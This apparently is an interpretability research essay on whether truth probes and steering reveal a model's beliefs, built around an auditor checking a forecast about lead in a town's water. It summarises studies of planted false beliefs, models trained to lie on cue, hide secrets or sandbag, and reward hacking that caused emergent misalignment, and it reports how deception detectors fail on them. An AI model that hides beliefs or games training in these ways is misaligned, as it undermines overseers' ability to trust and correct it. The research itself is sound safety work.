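Several recent experiments suggest that accurate probes do not usually find directions that models use, so the auditor still needs to steer. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines whether models admit that a hint influenced their answer. Across four types of hint on a set of science questions, the probe's AUROC was unrelated to the effect of steering, although four is a small sample. In the medical experiment, the probe's confidence about a particular case was also unrelated to how much steering changed that case (correlation −0.002).

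*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) breaks activations into simpler features and concludes that many of the features a probe relies on have little influence on behaviour, though some do affect it. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports a similar finding and addresses it by restricting probes to the directions that later layers respond to most. This lowered the probes' median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4% and substantially improved steering. An auditor who plans to steer should probably accept that loss of accuracy.

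A push that has no effect is harder to interpret. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, a probe could recover the truth perfectly from a model that had learned to mislead rivals, but small pushes along the probe's direction changed nothing. One version of the model gave no truthful answers in 1,000 conversations with rivals at any strength tested, but it had given none before steering either, so the experiment could detect only an increase. The model may not have used this direction, or it may have represented the truth there but been trained so strongly to hide it that a small push could not change the answer. An auditor looking for a concealed warning about lead could face the same ambiguity.

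### Following a belief to its consequences

Flipping one answer by steering is weak evidence that the model's belief changed, because many things can flip an answer. A person who came to expect more lead in the water would want more tests and a larger budget for filters, but would not change their opinion of the bus timetable. An auditor can check whether steering produces the same pattern in the model's answers.

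Researchers who edit models' knowledge already have a template for this. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, studied methods that change a single fact by altering a model's weights. If a model learns that Lionel Messi has moved to another team, it should also update the league he plays in, but not his mother's name. They wrote tests of six kinds:

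- facts that follow logically from the edit (if Prince has a new brother, the brother's siblings include Prince);
- facts that combine the edit with something about the new answer (the brother's profession);
- facts that reach the edit through something else (the siblings of the founder of Prince's record label);
- the same fact under another name for the subject;
- other correct answers to the same question, which should survive (Prince's other siblings);
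- unrelated facts about the same subject, which should not change (Prince's mother).

For the town, the auditor could add a neutral line to the council's documents, such as "One claim to consider is that lead will rise within a year", and steer along the truth direction only at the end of that line. The model would then answer questions in separate conversations, giving numbers or probabilities where possible. Before steering, the auditor would write down predictions like these:

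| Question | Steered towards "true" | Steered towards "false" |
|---|---|---|
| How often should the town test its taps? | More often | Less often |
| How much should it budget for filters and new pipes? | More | Less |
| Should it send households a public notice? | More likely yes | More likely no |
| Can schools stop filtering their water? | More likely no | More likely yes |
| Will lead rise in a nearby town that keeps its old chemical? | No change | No change |
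| What do the town's engineers expect, according to their report? | No change | No change |
| Will the new bus timetable shorten journeys? | No change | No change |

Unlike Othello, the town has no rules engine to confirm these predictions, but the auditor can check them against the model's own answers. Before steering, the auditor can tell the model in plain words to suppose that lead will rise, and drop any question whose answer doesn't then match the prediction. If this instruction doesn't change the model's answer about the budget, for example, the budget question can't show whether the steering worked.

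The controls need to be chosen as carefully as the questions. One is to push the model along random directions that disturb it as much as the truth direction does, which shows what a meaningless push does. Another is to use a direction learned from likely and unlikely text, which shows whether likelihood alone can produce the same result. A third is to apply the same push along the truth direction to an irrelevant line, such as "The town hall roof will need repairs". If that also makes the model recommend more tap tests, the push isn't specific to the claim about lead.

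A workable pass rule might use 20 questions that should change and 20 that should not. An answer counts as changed if it moves further than 95% of repeated runs without steering do, so about one of the 20 stable answers should appear to change by chance. The reading passes if:

1. at least 15 of the 20 answers that should change move the predicted way, and they move back the other way when the auditor reverses the push;
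2. no more than 3 of the 20 other answers change;
3. the decoded direction fits the predictions better than each of 99 random directions;
4. neither the likely-text direction nor the push on the irrelevant line satisfies the first two conditions.

If the decoded direction were no better than a random one, it would come first out of 100 only 1% of the time. The other thresholds are matters of judgement, but the auditor has to set them, along with the layer and strength of the push, before seeing any results about lead. Practising on settled claims can help the auditor choose them.

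### How often edits fail this kind of test

Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on several models, counting only successful edits and questions that the unedited model could answer. Even so, average accuracy ranged from 38% to 66%. One method scored 53.8% on logical consequences when the edit concerned a randomly chosen subject, but 5.5% when it concerned a popular one, perhaps because more facts depend on popular subjects. In a sample of failures, most wrong answers were new errors or refusals rather than the original fact, so the edits had usually changed something.

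Telling the model about the change worked much better than editing its weights. With a prompt beginning "Imagine that", a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters scored 82.5% on random facts, compared with 48.7% after an edit. The model could work out many of the consequences of a new fact, but the edit had not made the fact available in a way that let it do this reliably.

In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, across five editing methods on one model, 62.5% of the facts that should have changed did so correctly, but 64.7% of the facts that should have stayed the same went from right to wrong. This damage was more common where the model's representations of neighbouring facts were densely packed. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes how edits can also affect facts that seem unrelated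 to the edited one but lie close to it in the model's internal space.

These rates are only a rough guide because they come from editing weights, not from steering activations for one conversation. They do suggest that steering could fail the test even when the auditor has decoded the belief correctly, and a failure is often better evidence about the steering method than about the belief.

### A general push towards "true"

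One objection is that steering may only make the model more inclined to agree, or to say "true". *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models steering as shifting a concept's log-odds by the same amount for every input. A shift of 1 would raise a probability from 50% to 73%, or from 10% to 23%. Such a shift could raise the probability of a public notice without involving any belief about lead. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they may have partly biased the choice of answer directly, because they kept steering while the model wrote its final answer.

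The consequences test can expose a simple bias of this kind. The question about schools should move towards "no" while the question about a public notice moves towards "yes", so a general preference for "yes" would get one of them wrong. Steering only at the end of the claim also avoids steering the answer directly. The invented facts about Messi are further evidence against a bias towards one answer, since the model changed its reasons as well as its conclusion.

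General alarm is a harder explanation to rule out. If steering made the model more worried about everything, the model might recommend more tests, a larger budget, a public notice and filters in schools. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) finds that steering systematically affects behaviours other than the intended one, and in *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model's belief about sadness in a story also affected its belief about anger. So the test needs questions about other dangers, including lead in a town that isn't changing its chemical. Some side effects are reasonable, since sad characters are often angry too, so the auditor has to choose these questions carefully.

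### Activations the model never produces

Another objection is that a push may create activations that no ordinary text would produce. The model's behaviour would then be poor evidence of how it normally works. There is good evidence that strong pushes do damage. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steered answers had an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompting methods, and their coherence fell by a similar amount. Cox and colleagues also found that models failed to give a usable answer more often as the push grew stronger.

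Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping the push within the range that natural sentences produce, as Marks and Tegmark did when they scaled theirs to the gap between average true and false statements. They can also check that a weaker push has a weaker effect of the same kind. Another option is patching, where the auditor takes activations from the same documents with "lead pipes" in place of "plastic pipes" and inserts them at the matching point. These activations occur naturally, but their combination with the rest of the run may not. They also carry everything else the model associates with lead pipes. Agreement between patching and steering would be more convincing than either result alone.

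### Explaining the result after the fact

Suppose steering makes the model recommend more tests but leaves its cost estimates unchanged. An auditor who wants the reading to be right could say that the model predicts more lead but assigns filters a low price, or that steering accidentally disturbed a separate representation of money. If the auditor can add enough explanations like these, no result could count against the reading.

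*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with a dialogue. Sofia is sure that A causes B, so she predicts that forcing B to equal 5 will leave A unchanged. Omar does something that makes B equal 5, but A changes too. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well, and tells him to try again. When he gets the result she predicted, she takes it as confirmation. Her prediction could not have failed, because she counted an action as an intervention on B alone only if A stayed unchanged.

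Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under Sofia's rule, every causal model that fits the original observations also passes every experiment, including a model in which B causes A. They also show that anyone who accepts four reasonable-sounding requirements must accept this circular rule. The first is that an action counts as an intervention whenever it has the effects the model predicts for that intervention. The second is that one action shouldn't count as two interventions with different predicted effects. The third is that the interpretation shouldn't depend on which other interventions are under consideration, and the fourth is that an intervention shouldn't create new dependencies between variables.

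Researchers therefore have to drop at least one requirement. For example, they can allow only interventions that set a variable independently of its usual causes, so that an effect no such intervention can explain counts against the model. Similarly, an auditor can declare in advance that a particular push, at a particular place and strength, counts as raising the belief about lead. If the cost estimates then don't change, they count as failures. This assumption might still be wrong, but the auditor can no longer adjust it to rescue the reading.

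### What a pass is worth

Suppose a correct reading passes the consequences test only 30% of the time, because steering is crude, and a general tendency towards alarm passes 2% of the time. If the auditor starts with even odds between the two, a pass raises the probability of the reading to 94%, while a failure lowers it only to 42%. These figures are invented, but researchers could estimate real ones on models they have trained to hold a known belief, or where a program can check each step of the work. In rewording tests, failures were more informative than passes, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

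The test is much weaker at ruling out the possibility that the direction represents a human judge's verdict. If the model writes its advice by working out what a competent engineer would conclude, changing that conclusion should change the tests, the budget and the notice in the same way. The question about the engineers' report helps only if the model represents those engineers' views separately from a competent engineer's verdict in general. If a direction representing a human judge's verdict would pass 25% of the time, a pass raises the probability of the reading only from 50% to 55%.

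Passing this test is strong evidence that the model uses the representation, but no evidence that lead will rise. The test also requires the auditor to steer the model the other way, and if that worked, the model would recommend fewer tests and a smaller budget just as coherently.

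## Models trained to hold known beliefs

Researchers can also check a probe by testing it on a *planted belief*, which is a belief they put into the model themselves. They train the model on text that treats some claim as true, then see whether the probe finds the belief. The training gives them a reason to expect the belief that doesn't depend on any probe.

This design addresses the attribution question, so it needs no simulator of the world. It may also help rule out the rival explanation that the other checks struggled to exclude, which is that the probe tracks what a competent person would say. If the planted claim is false, such a probe should classify it as false, while a probe that tracks the model's belief should classify it as true. However, the design tests the probe and not the particular reading, so even if a probe finds dozens of planted beliefs, the town's auditor still has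 to assume that it works equally well on a belief about lead that the model formed by itself.

### Planting a false fact

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted false facts with a technique called *synthetic document finetuning*. For each fact, they wrote several paragraphs describing a world where it is true, including supporting evidence and likely consequences. A language model turned this description into tens of thousands of documents, such as academic papers, news articles and textbooks. The team then trained Llama-3.3-70B on 40,000 of these documents, each starting with a masked tag, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the tag and the web pages, the model tended to mention the false fact when answering unrelated questions.

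The facts fell into four classes, roughly in order of how hard they were to plant:

| Class | Example of a planted claim | What the model already knows |
|---|---|---|
| After the knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicts it |
| Before the knowledge cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | News reports that contradict it |
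| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science that contradicts it |

For comparison, the researchers tried stating the fact in a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation), using the most convincing of 20 versions. They also tried editing the fact directly in the model's weights.

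### Generality and robustness

Slocum and colleagues measured the depth of a belief in three ways. The first was *generality*, meaning that the model uses the belief in tasks that don't mention it. One model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers tested the belief in a practical task by asking the model to write code for a smart oven. They tested a causal implication by asking about safety rules in commercial bakeries. They also asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget as a *Fermi estimate*, a rough calculation from several guessed quantities. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so a model that holds this belief should give a different budget.

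The synthetic documents and the system prompts did well on these tests, though less well on egregiously false claims in the practical tasks. The edits to the weights mostly failed. Some beliefs also affected the models' answers on distantly related topics. For example, a model trained on the false law of gravity gave a different estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

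The second measure was *robustness*. The researchers told the model that its training had included something false and asked it to answer from first principles. They also asked it to find the error in a text that assumed the planted fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns of conversation. The prompted models often abandoned the planted fact, but those trained on documents mostly kept it, except when it was among the least plausible. Extra reasoning made little difference. When a Qwen model trained on the cake documents reasoned at length, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice, but its final answer was still 450°F.

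The tests sometimes gave conflicting results. The model with the false law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. An auditor who ran only one of these tests would have misjudged how settled the belief was.

### What probes found

The third measure was *internal representation*. Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on general knowledge questions and applied them to pairs of statements, one giving the planted claim and the other the fact it had displaced. For most facts outside the egregious class, the probes classified the planted claim as true and the displaced fact as false. This is a good result for the probes because their output matched the model's training even where that training was false, although they had learned from true statements about other subjects.

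The same probes gave similar readings for facts that appeared only in a system prompt, although the prompted models readily abandoned those facts when challenged. The prompt may have temporarily changed what the models believed, and the challenge may have changed it back. Or the probes may respond partly to claims in the text before a statement. That would matter to the town, because the council's documents contain many claims, and the readings could partly reflect those claims rather than the model's beliefs.

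In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in Llama-3.1-8B and collected 20 more facts that they had not planted. They trained *adversarial probes* to separate the false facts from all the true ones, testing each probe on a subject left out of its training. The planted true facts served as a control, because without them a probe could succeed by detecting which facts came from synthetic documents.

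These probes detected most of the planted falsehoods, but missed every one dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A linear probe could not distinguish the model's representations of the most plausible falsehoods from those of genuine knowledge. The falsehoods that the probes did detect are harder to interpret because, as Slocum and colleagues point out, a model might represent a planted fact differently without disbelieving it. When they analyzed one adversarial probe, they found that it relied partly on how "normal" a statement seemed, and the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

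So a false belief can be general, robust and represented in the same way as a true one. Passing all three kinds of test is evidence that the model holds a belief, but not that the belief is accurate. The forecast about lead most resembles the facts dated after the cutoff, because nothing in the training data records how it turned out. If the model had come to believe from a manufacturer's misleading brochures that the new chemical was harmless, that belief could well pass every test in this set.

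These results also don't fully rule out the possibility that a probe tracks what a human judge would say. The synthetic documents describe a world where bakers and textbooks agree on 450°F, so training may have changed both what the model believes and what it expects a competent baker to say.

### A planted belief that didn't carry over

In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied how a planted belief affects what a model learns next. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by ending a program before the tests can run. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in unrelated ways, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Telling the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case prevents most of the effect. Jose and Stastny wanted to know whether planting that belief before the training would also prevent it.

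They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then ran depth tests, most adapted from Slocum and colleagues, covering direct questions, practical tasks, causal implications, criticism and debate. They also asked the model to judge examples of reward hacking, including some of its own outputs. On every test, the trained model expressed the planted belief much more than the original model did.

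Next they trained the model on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, rewarding it for passing, so that hacking was the way to score well. If the planted belief had worked like the instruction, the model should have learned to hack without becoming misaligned more generally. Instead it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its four training runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on a combined measure of misbehaviour, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents.

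Part of that difference existed before the model learned to hack, because the documents alone made it do much worse on one of the misbehaviour tests. But the result holds without that test, since learning to hack still raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 in the model trained on the documents, and only from 0.265 to 0.298 in the original model.

A second experiment shows that planted beliefs can sometimes steer later learning. Jose and Stastny trained a model on documents claiming that reward hackers tend to judge actions by their consequences. After this model learned to hack, it gave many more consequence-based answers to ethical questions. The original model's answers changed little when it learned to hack without first seeing the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between hacking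 and bad behaviour that the model presumably learned from its original training text.

The depth tests therefore measured how the model talked about reward hacking and acted on the idea at the time, but they did not check whether the older association had weakened, which is an important omission. I would still not conclude that the belief was fake.

A model could sincerely hold the new belief while an older, stronger association determines what it learns from hacking. The experiment also covered one model and one training environment, and the planted idea was partly a value judgement. The researchers ran no probes, which might have revealed a conflict that the behavioural tests missed.

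### False answers on cue

An earlier design trains a model to give false answers in some contexts and relies on knowledge the model already has. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic mistakes when the name was "Bob". When checking sums, for example, Bob accepts an answer whose first digit is one too high, so he would call "37 + 15 = 62" true.

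The researchers trained probes only on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. A probe that tracks the correct answer and one that tracks the answer the model is about to output could do equally well in training, but they would give different results on Bob's questions. In the middle layers, the probes mostly still tracked the correct answer, and the best method closed 89% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

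The researchers also trained probes on Alice's easiest questions and tested them on Bob's hardest, which is closer to the auditor's position. The best method closed 75% of the gap, which ran on average from an AUROC of 0.53 to 0.87, so it reached about 0.79. CCS, which searches for a truth direction using only coherence, closed 54% of the gap when trained on Alice's easy questions but only 15% when trained on all the questions. Perhaps the mixture made the difference between the two characters more prominent than truth.

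These results show that the correct answer can remain readable while a model gives a wrong one, but not that the model knows it is answering falsely. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) compares models trained on such cues with a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The dog misleads its owner but may have no view of what the owner thinks. A model might likewise have learned a reflex, or learned that the cue changes which answer counts as right.

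### Models that keep a secret

A model that hides a belief but still acts on it offers better evidence. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) trained some models to treat the user as a man or a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's gender, and others to hint at a secret word without saying it. Researchers know what each model was trained to hide, so they can check whether a reader recovers it. The same check works for readers that describe activations in ordinary language.

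Cooney tested whether training had instilled the gender belief, using new tasks where gender matters but nobody asks about it. For example, the French for "I was pleased" ends differently for a man and a woman. The model that Cywiński and colleagues had trained to believe that the user was female still assumed the user was male 23% of the time. If a probe failed to find the belief in that model, the training might be at fault rather than the probe.

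The problem seems common. Cooney surveyed seven families of publicly available models with hidden behaviours and judged that none came with evidence of belief strong enough to support confident claims about lie detectors. In several cases, researchers had checked only that the model behaved as intended.

### Circularity

Smith and colleagues came to think that planting beliefs in a model mostly replaces one verification problem with another, though they had once hoped it would supply reliable labels for testing detectors. To find out whether the training worked, researchers have to question the model, examine its behaviour or read its activations, as they would for any other belief. If a probe fails to find a planted belief, the probe may be faulty or the belief may be absent. If researchers use the probe to confirm that the belief is there, they can't also count that result as evidence that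 the probe works.

The better a model hides a belief, the harder it is to confirm that the model has it. Researchers still want models that hide their beliefs well for testing detectors, since a detector is hardly needed for a model that states its belief when asked.

A planted belief may also depend on context. Smith and colleagues told Gemini, Google's model, that it was Qwen, a model made by Alibaba. They then found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and concluded that the prompt had probably changed what it believed about itself. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect. When other prompts cast Gemini as a character, such as a secret service agent, asking it to stop role-playing almost always brought back its usual identity. A false statement might therefore be a lie, a performance or a sincere mistake, depending on details of the prompt.

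Models might also suspect that researchers planted a belief to test them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) describes a search for such suspicions in about 80,000 samples of models' reasoning. The automated graders raised many false alarms, and the researchers did not check how many real suspicions the strongest grader missed.

### Telling belief from role-play

Using probes and behavioural tests together can help separate these cases. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* covers models trained to speak as historical figures, such as a Darwin who believes light travels through the aether. On a scale where the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1, this training raised the scores of the characters' false beliefs by only 0.05 in Llama-3.3-70B. When challenged, the models defended those beliefs 14% of the time.

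In models with emergent misalignment, by contrast, probe readings for false statements about historical atrocities rose by 0.28, and the models defended false statements 56% of the time. A more intensive form of character training produced an intermediate rise of 0.12, but its models defended their characters' false beliefs 62% of the time. Judged by behaviour alone, the beliefs it produced would have looked at least as deep as those from emergent misalignment.

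The two kinds of evidence also agreed weakly on individual statements. The role-playing models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above. Unrelated measures would show no such difference. The probes may still be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is, which could also affect how readily a model defends it.

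These findings fit the Gemini experiment. Prompting a model to play a role seems to leave its representation of truth mostly unchanged, but presenting a plausible claim as fact in a prompt may change it, as Slocum and colleagues found with their system prompts.

### Possible ways round the problem

Smith and colleagues assess five workarounds, planting beliefs among them, and consider none sufficient alone:

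| Workaround | Advantage | Remaining difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Look for known falsehoods instead of intent to deceive | Examples are easier to produce | Researchers still have to establish what the model believes |
| Use the model's written reasoning as the label | It is often unambiguous in current models | Future models may not write down their deception |
| Plant a belief by training | It can produce beliefs that influence behaviour | Checking the planting needs the usual belief tests |
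| Study behaviour in realistic settings | Actions can reveal beliefs better than words | There are more possible explanations for each action |
| Hope that detectors generalise from simple cases | This has often worked in machine learning | Nobody can confirm it without harder labelled cases |

Some researchers see the most promise in planted beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts. The gender secret is an example, because the belief shows in a translation even when the model denies it. Role-play could still explain some of this behaviour.

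Cooney accepts the circularity and tries to limit its effect by verifying beliefs with one kind of evidence and testing readers on another. Cooney trained 13 models that reason in writing before they answer. In its reasoning, a model might write that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then deny it in the answer. Because the training examples included such reasoning, the model could have learned to write it without holding the belief, so Cooney also used the tasks where gender matters only indirectly. The newer of two base models behaved as intended in 78% of these cases and the older in 60%. Models trained to underperform at maths reasoned about doing so on 94% of new maths questions.

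The detectors did badly on these better-verified beliefs. They were scored by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, where guessing scores 0.5. A probe trained on honest and deceptive statements fell from 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt to 0.52 on the trained models. A probe that reads the activations as the model answers "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The second probe still scored 0.85 when the gender secret came from a prompt instead of training, so the training probably made the lie harder to detect.

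Another language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but this method had an advantage because Cooney had used the same kind of reasoning to verify that the trained models held their beliefs. The same bias would arise if researchers verified planted beliefs with one probe and tested another probe on them.

A model trained directly on a depth test may also learn to pass it without believing the fact more deeply. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained a model to believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt. After training on 10,000 facts, the model acted on new ones without citing the prompt in 86% of answers to simple questions, up from 9%. When they also rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag, it did better on some depth tests, but it may only have learned not to mention where the fact came from.

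They therefore added a measure that was not used in the reward, counting how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when they decoded the middle layers. The original model produced many such words when given a false fact, while the trained model treated the fact much like a true one. As a control, they checked a model with one planted belief, which produced these words for other false facts but not for the planted one.

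### From planted beliefs to the town

Circularity matters less if researchers need only a rough idea of how many planted beliefs took hold. Suppose they plant 100 false claims about water systems, and behavioural tests suggest that the model believes 90 of them. If a probe reads 80 of the 100 as true, it must have found between 70 and 80 of the 90, or 78% to 89%. Suppose it also reads 10 of the 100 as true in an untrained copy of the model, which has no reason to believe them. The likelihood ratio for a positive reading is then between 7.8 and 8.9, enough to raise the probability that the model holds a belief from 50% to about 89%. (The figures are invented.)

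This calculation gives the auditor something the earlier checks had to assume, but it relies, perhaps optimistically, on the belief about lead being as readable as the planted ones. Researchers can verify only beliefs that show up somewhere, and a belief that a model hides everywhere may also be harder to read. Planting beliefs can also change the model in other ways. Sutradhar and Roger found that models trained on documents about a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from invented ones.

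The auditor could also design the documents so that the model's belief differs from the verdict it expects from a human judge. The documents might report measurements that imply rising lead but quote engineers who expect no change. If the trained model then recommends more tap tests but still predicts that engineers would see no danger, the two differ, and the auditor can check which one a probe's reading matches.

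## Agreement between decoding methods and the problem of shared errors

Suppose three readers of the town's model, built in different ways, all decode "lead will rise within a year". Their agreement seems more convincing than a single reading. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) gives the usual explanation that averaging forecasts works because the forecasters' errors are partly independent and tend to cancel out, while the information they share remains. How much the extra readers add therefore depends on how independent their errors are.

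### Two readers that are each right 90% of the time

Suppose two readers each classify 90% of statements correctly. Assume that true and false statements are equally common, and that each reader mistakes true for false as often as false for true. If their errors are independent, both are right 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), both are wrong 1% of the time, and they disagree the other 18% of the time. When they agree, they are right 98.8% of the time (0.81/0.82).

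A *shared error* is a mistake that two methods make together because they have a common cause. Shared errors make the readers' errors correlated. If the correlation is ρ among both true and false statements, the chance that both readers are right and the chance that both are wrong each rise by ρ × 0.9 × 0.1:

| Error correlation | Both right | Both wrong | Disagree | A shared verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
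| 0 | 81% | 1% | 18% | 98.8% |
| 0.5 | 85.5% | 5.5% | 9% | 94.0% |
| 0.9 | 89.1% | 9.1% | 1.8% | 90.7% |

When one reader judges a statement true, the odds that it is true are multiplied by 9. A second reader that agrees multiplies the odds by another 9 if the two readers' errors are independent, but by only about 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and about 1.1 if the correlation is 0.9.

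The readers also agree more often as their agreement becomes less informative. Two readers that were each 99% accurate and made independent errors would agree on 98.0% of statements, close to the 98.2% in the bottom row. So high agreement could mean that both readers are very accurate or that they make the same mistakes.

The reliability of agreement also depends on how common true statements are assumed to be. If lead rises after only one in ten such changes, methods that agree it will rise are right 90% of the time when their errors are independent and 63% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

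For larger groups, researchers often use a formula for the effective number of methods:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Suppose an auditor averages the results of n decoding methods whose errors have an average correlation of ρ. If the errors were independent, averaging would divide their variance by n. Correlation multiplies that result by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the average varies as much as an average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent methods. With a correlation of 0.5, two methods count as about 1.3 independent ones, and ten count as about 1.8. Adding more methods never raises this effective number above 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case.

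*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. The average error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine agreed on 319 of 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those. Nine independent judges of similar accuracy would have been right on 99.99% of the items where they all agreed.

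### What readers of one model have in common

Decoding methods applied to the same model have more in common than nine separate models do, partly because they use the same activations. If the model followed an odd line of reasoning in that run, or the auditor chose a layer where truth is hard to read, every method will be less reliable.

Decoding methods also often learn from the same statements. In the number comparisons that Garg examined, wording alone predicts nearly every label, so any method trained on the labels could learn the wording instead of the truth. The truth probes in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* may similarly have learned coherence or likelihood, and probes trained with a different algorithm could easily do the same. A shared fault can even make a whole set of probes score below chance, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* cautions that such a score does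 not by itself show that the model no longer represents the truth.

The labels also usually come from the same people or reference works. If the labellers share a misconception about chemistry, every probe trained on their labels will learn from the same wrong examples. Even if the labels are all correct, the probes may all learn to predict what a competent labeller would say rather than what the model believes. This possibility was also hard to rule out with rewording, coherence and steering.

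The last common cause is the model's own mistakes. If the model wrongly expects lead to rise, every faithful reader will decode that expectation. This is a shared error only if the readers are being used to predict whether lead will rise, rather than to find out what the model believes.

Agreement between readers can be much stronger evidence of what the model believes than of what is true. Suppose the model is right about 80% of such forecasts, and two readers each report its belief correctly 95% of the time, with independent misreadings. When the readers agree, their answer matches the model's belief 99.7% of the time but matches the facts only 79.8% of the time. Measured against the facts, their errors have a correlation of 0.73, even though the readers never influence each other. Adding more readers would make the auditor surer of what the model expects, but the water engineer would still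 have a forecast that is right only about 80% of the time.

Before measuring how correlated two decoding methods' errors are, researchers have to decide what counts as an error. For the attribution question, an error is a decoded belief that differs from what the model believes, which researchers can check only where they have independent evidence of the model's belief. For the accuracy question, an error is a decoded belief that differs from the facts.

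### Comparing methods on the same model

An early study, *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two small models from before the era of chatbots, on three sets of questions. It compared the probabilities the models gave to possible answers with the output of a linear probe on the last layer. The probes were more accurate in all six combinations of model and question set, by 0.7 to 20.6 percentage points.

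Liu and colleagues sorted such disagreements, which other researchers had taken as a sign that models "lie", by how confident each method was. Often the model gave a confident wrong answer while the probe was unsure, which they called confabulation. In other cases, each method did better on a different subset of questions. The pattern most like deception, in which the model and the probe confidently contradicted each other and the probe was right, was common in only one of the three datasets, where the probe also made many errors.

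They also mixed the two probabilities, choosing the weights on 500 labelled examples. In four of the six combinations, the mixture was more accurate than the probe alone. On science questions, for example, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% accurate, the probe 88.6% and the mixture 90.5%. So the two methods' errors must have been partly independent, although both methods drew on the same model. For the town, a gap between the decoded forecast and the model's written advice is therefore weak evidence of concealment, and a match between them is more informative than a match between two similar probes.

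*Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways to tell whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. The methods were training a classifier on the model's activations, using the probability of the answer, asking the model for its confidence, asking it whether its answer was correct, asking it whether it needed more information, and adding "none of the above" to the options. With the same model, questions and prompt, some pairs of methods agreed on only 7% of questions.

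That figure probably exaggerates how much the methods conflict. Each method uses a threshold to turn its signal into a yes or no, and some of the thresholds were extreme. One was 0.98, which made the method reject nearly every answer, and another was 0.01, which made it accept nearly every answer. If one method accepts 5% of answers and another accepts 95%, they can agree on at most 10%, even if they rank the questions identically. High agreement can be just as misleading, since two methods that each accept a random 90% of answers will agree on about 82% of them. Before giving much weight to a rate of agreement, an auditor should therefore compare the methods' rankings or use settled questions to adjust their scores.

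The two methods that agreed most often, on 62% to 89% of questions, were asking whether the model needed more information and adding "none of the above" as an answer option. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these two methods rely on related signals. The classifier on activations agreed less with the other methods, perhaps because it relied on a different signal. The methods did not reliably agree more when the models were larger.

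Agreement can also hide whether a probe has found anything specific to the model it reads. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using only activations from the end of the question. Some probes read the model's own activations, while others read those of a different model given the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave little or no advantage.

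This could mean that the probes detected only how hard a question was, which any model might represent. But the models also succeeded or failed together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so a probe that predicted one model's success would usually predict another's. Ashuach and colleagues therefore tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On factual questions, probes on the model's own activations now did better in all nine comparisons, closing roughly 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. On maths problems, they still had no advantage.

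An auditor could run the same control in the town by training a similar probe on a second model and giving that model the council's documents. If both probes decode "lead will rise", the two models may hold the same belief, or both probes may be responding to something obvious in the documents. The most informative cases would be past forecasts on which the two models gave different answers.

### When separate models make the same mistake

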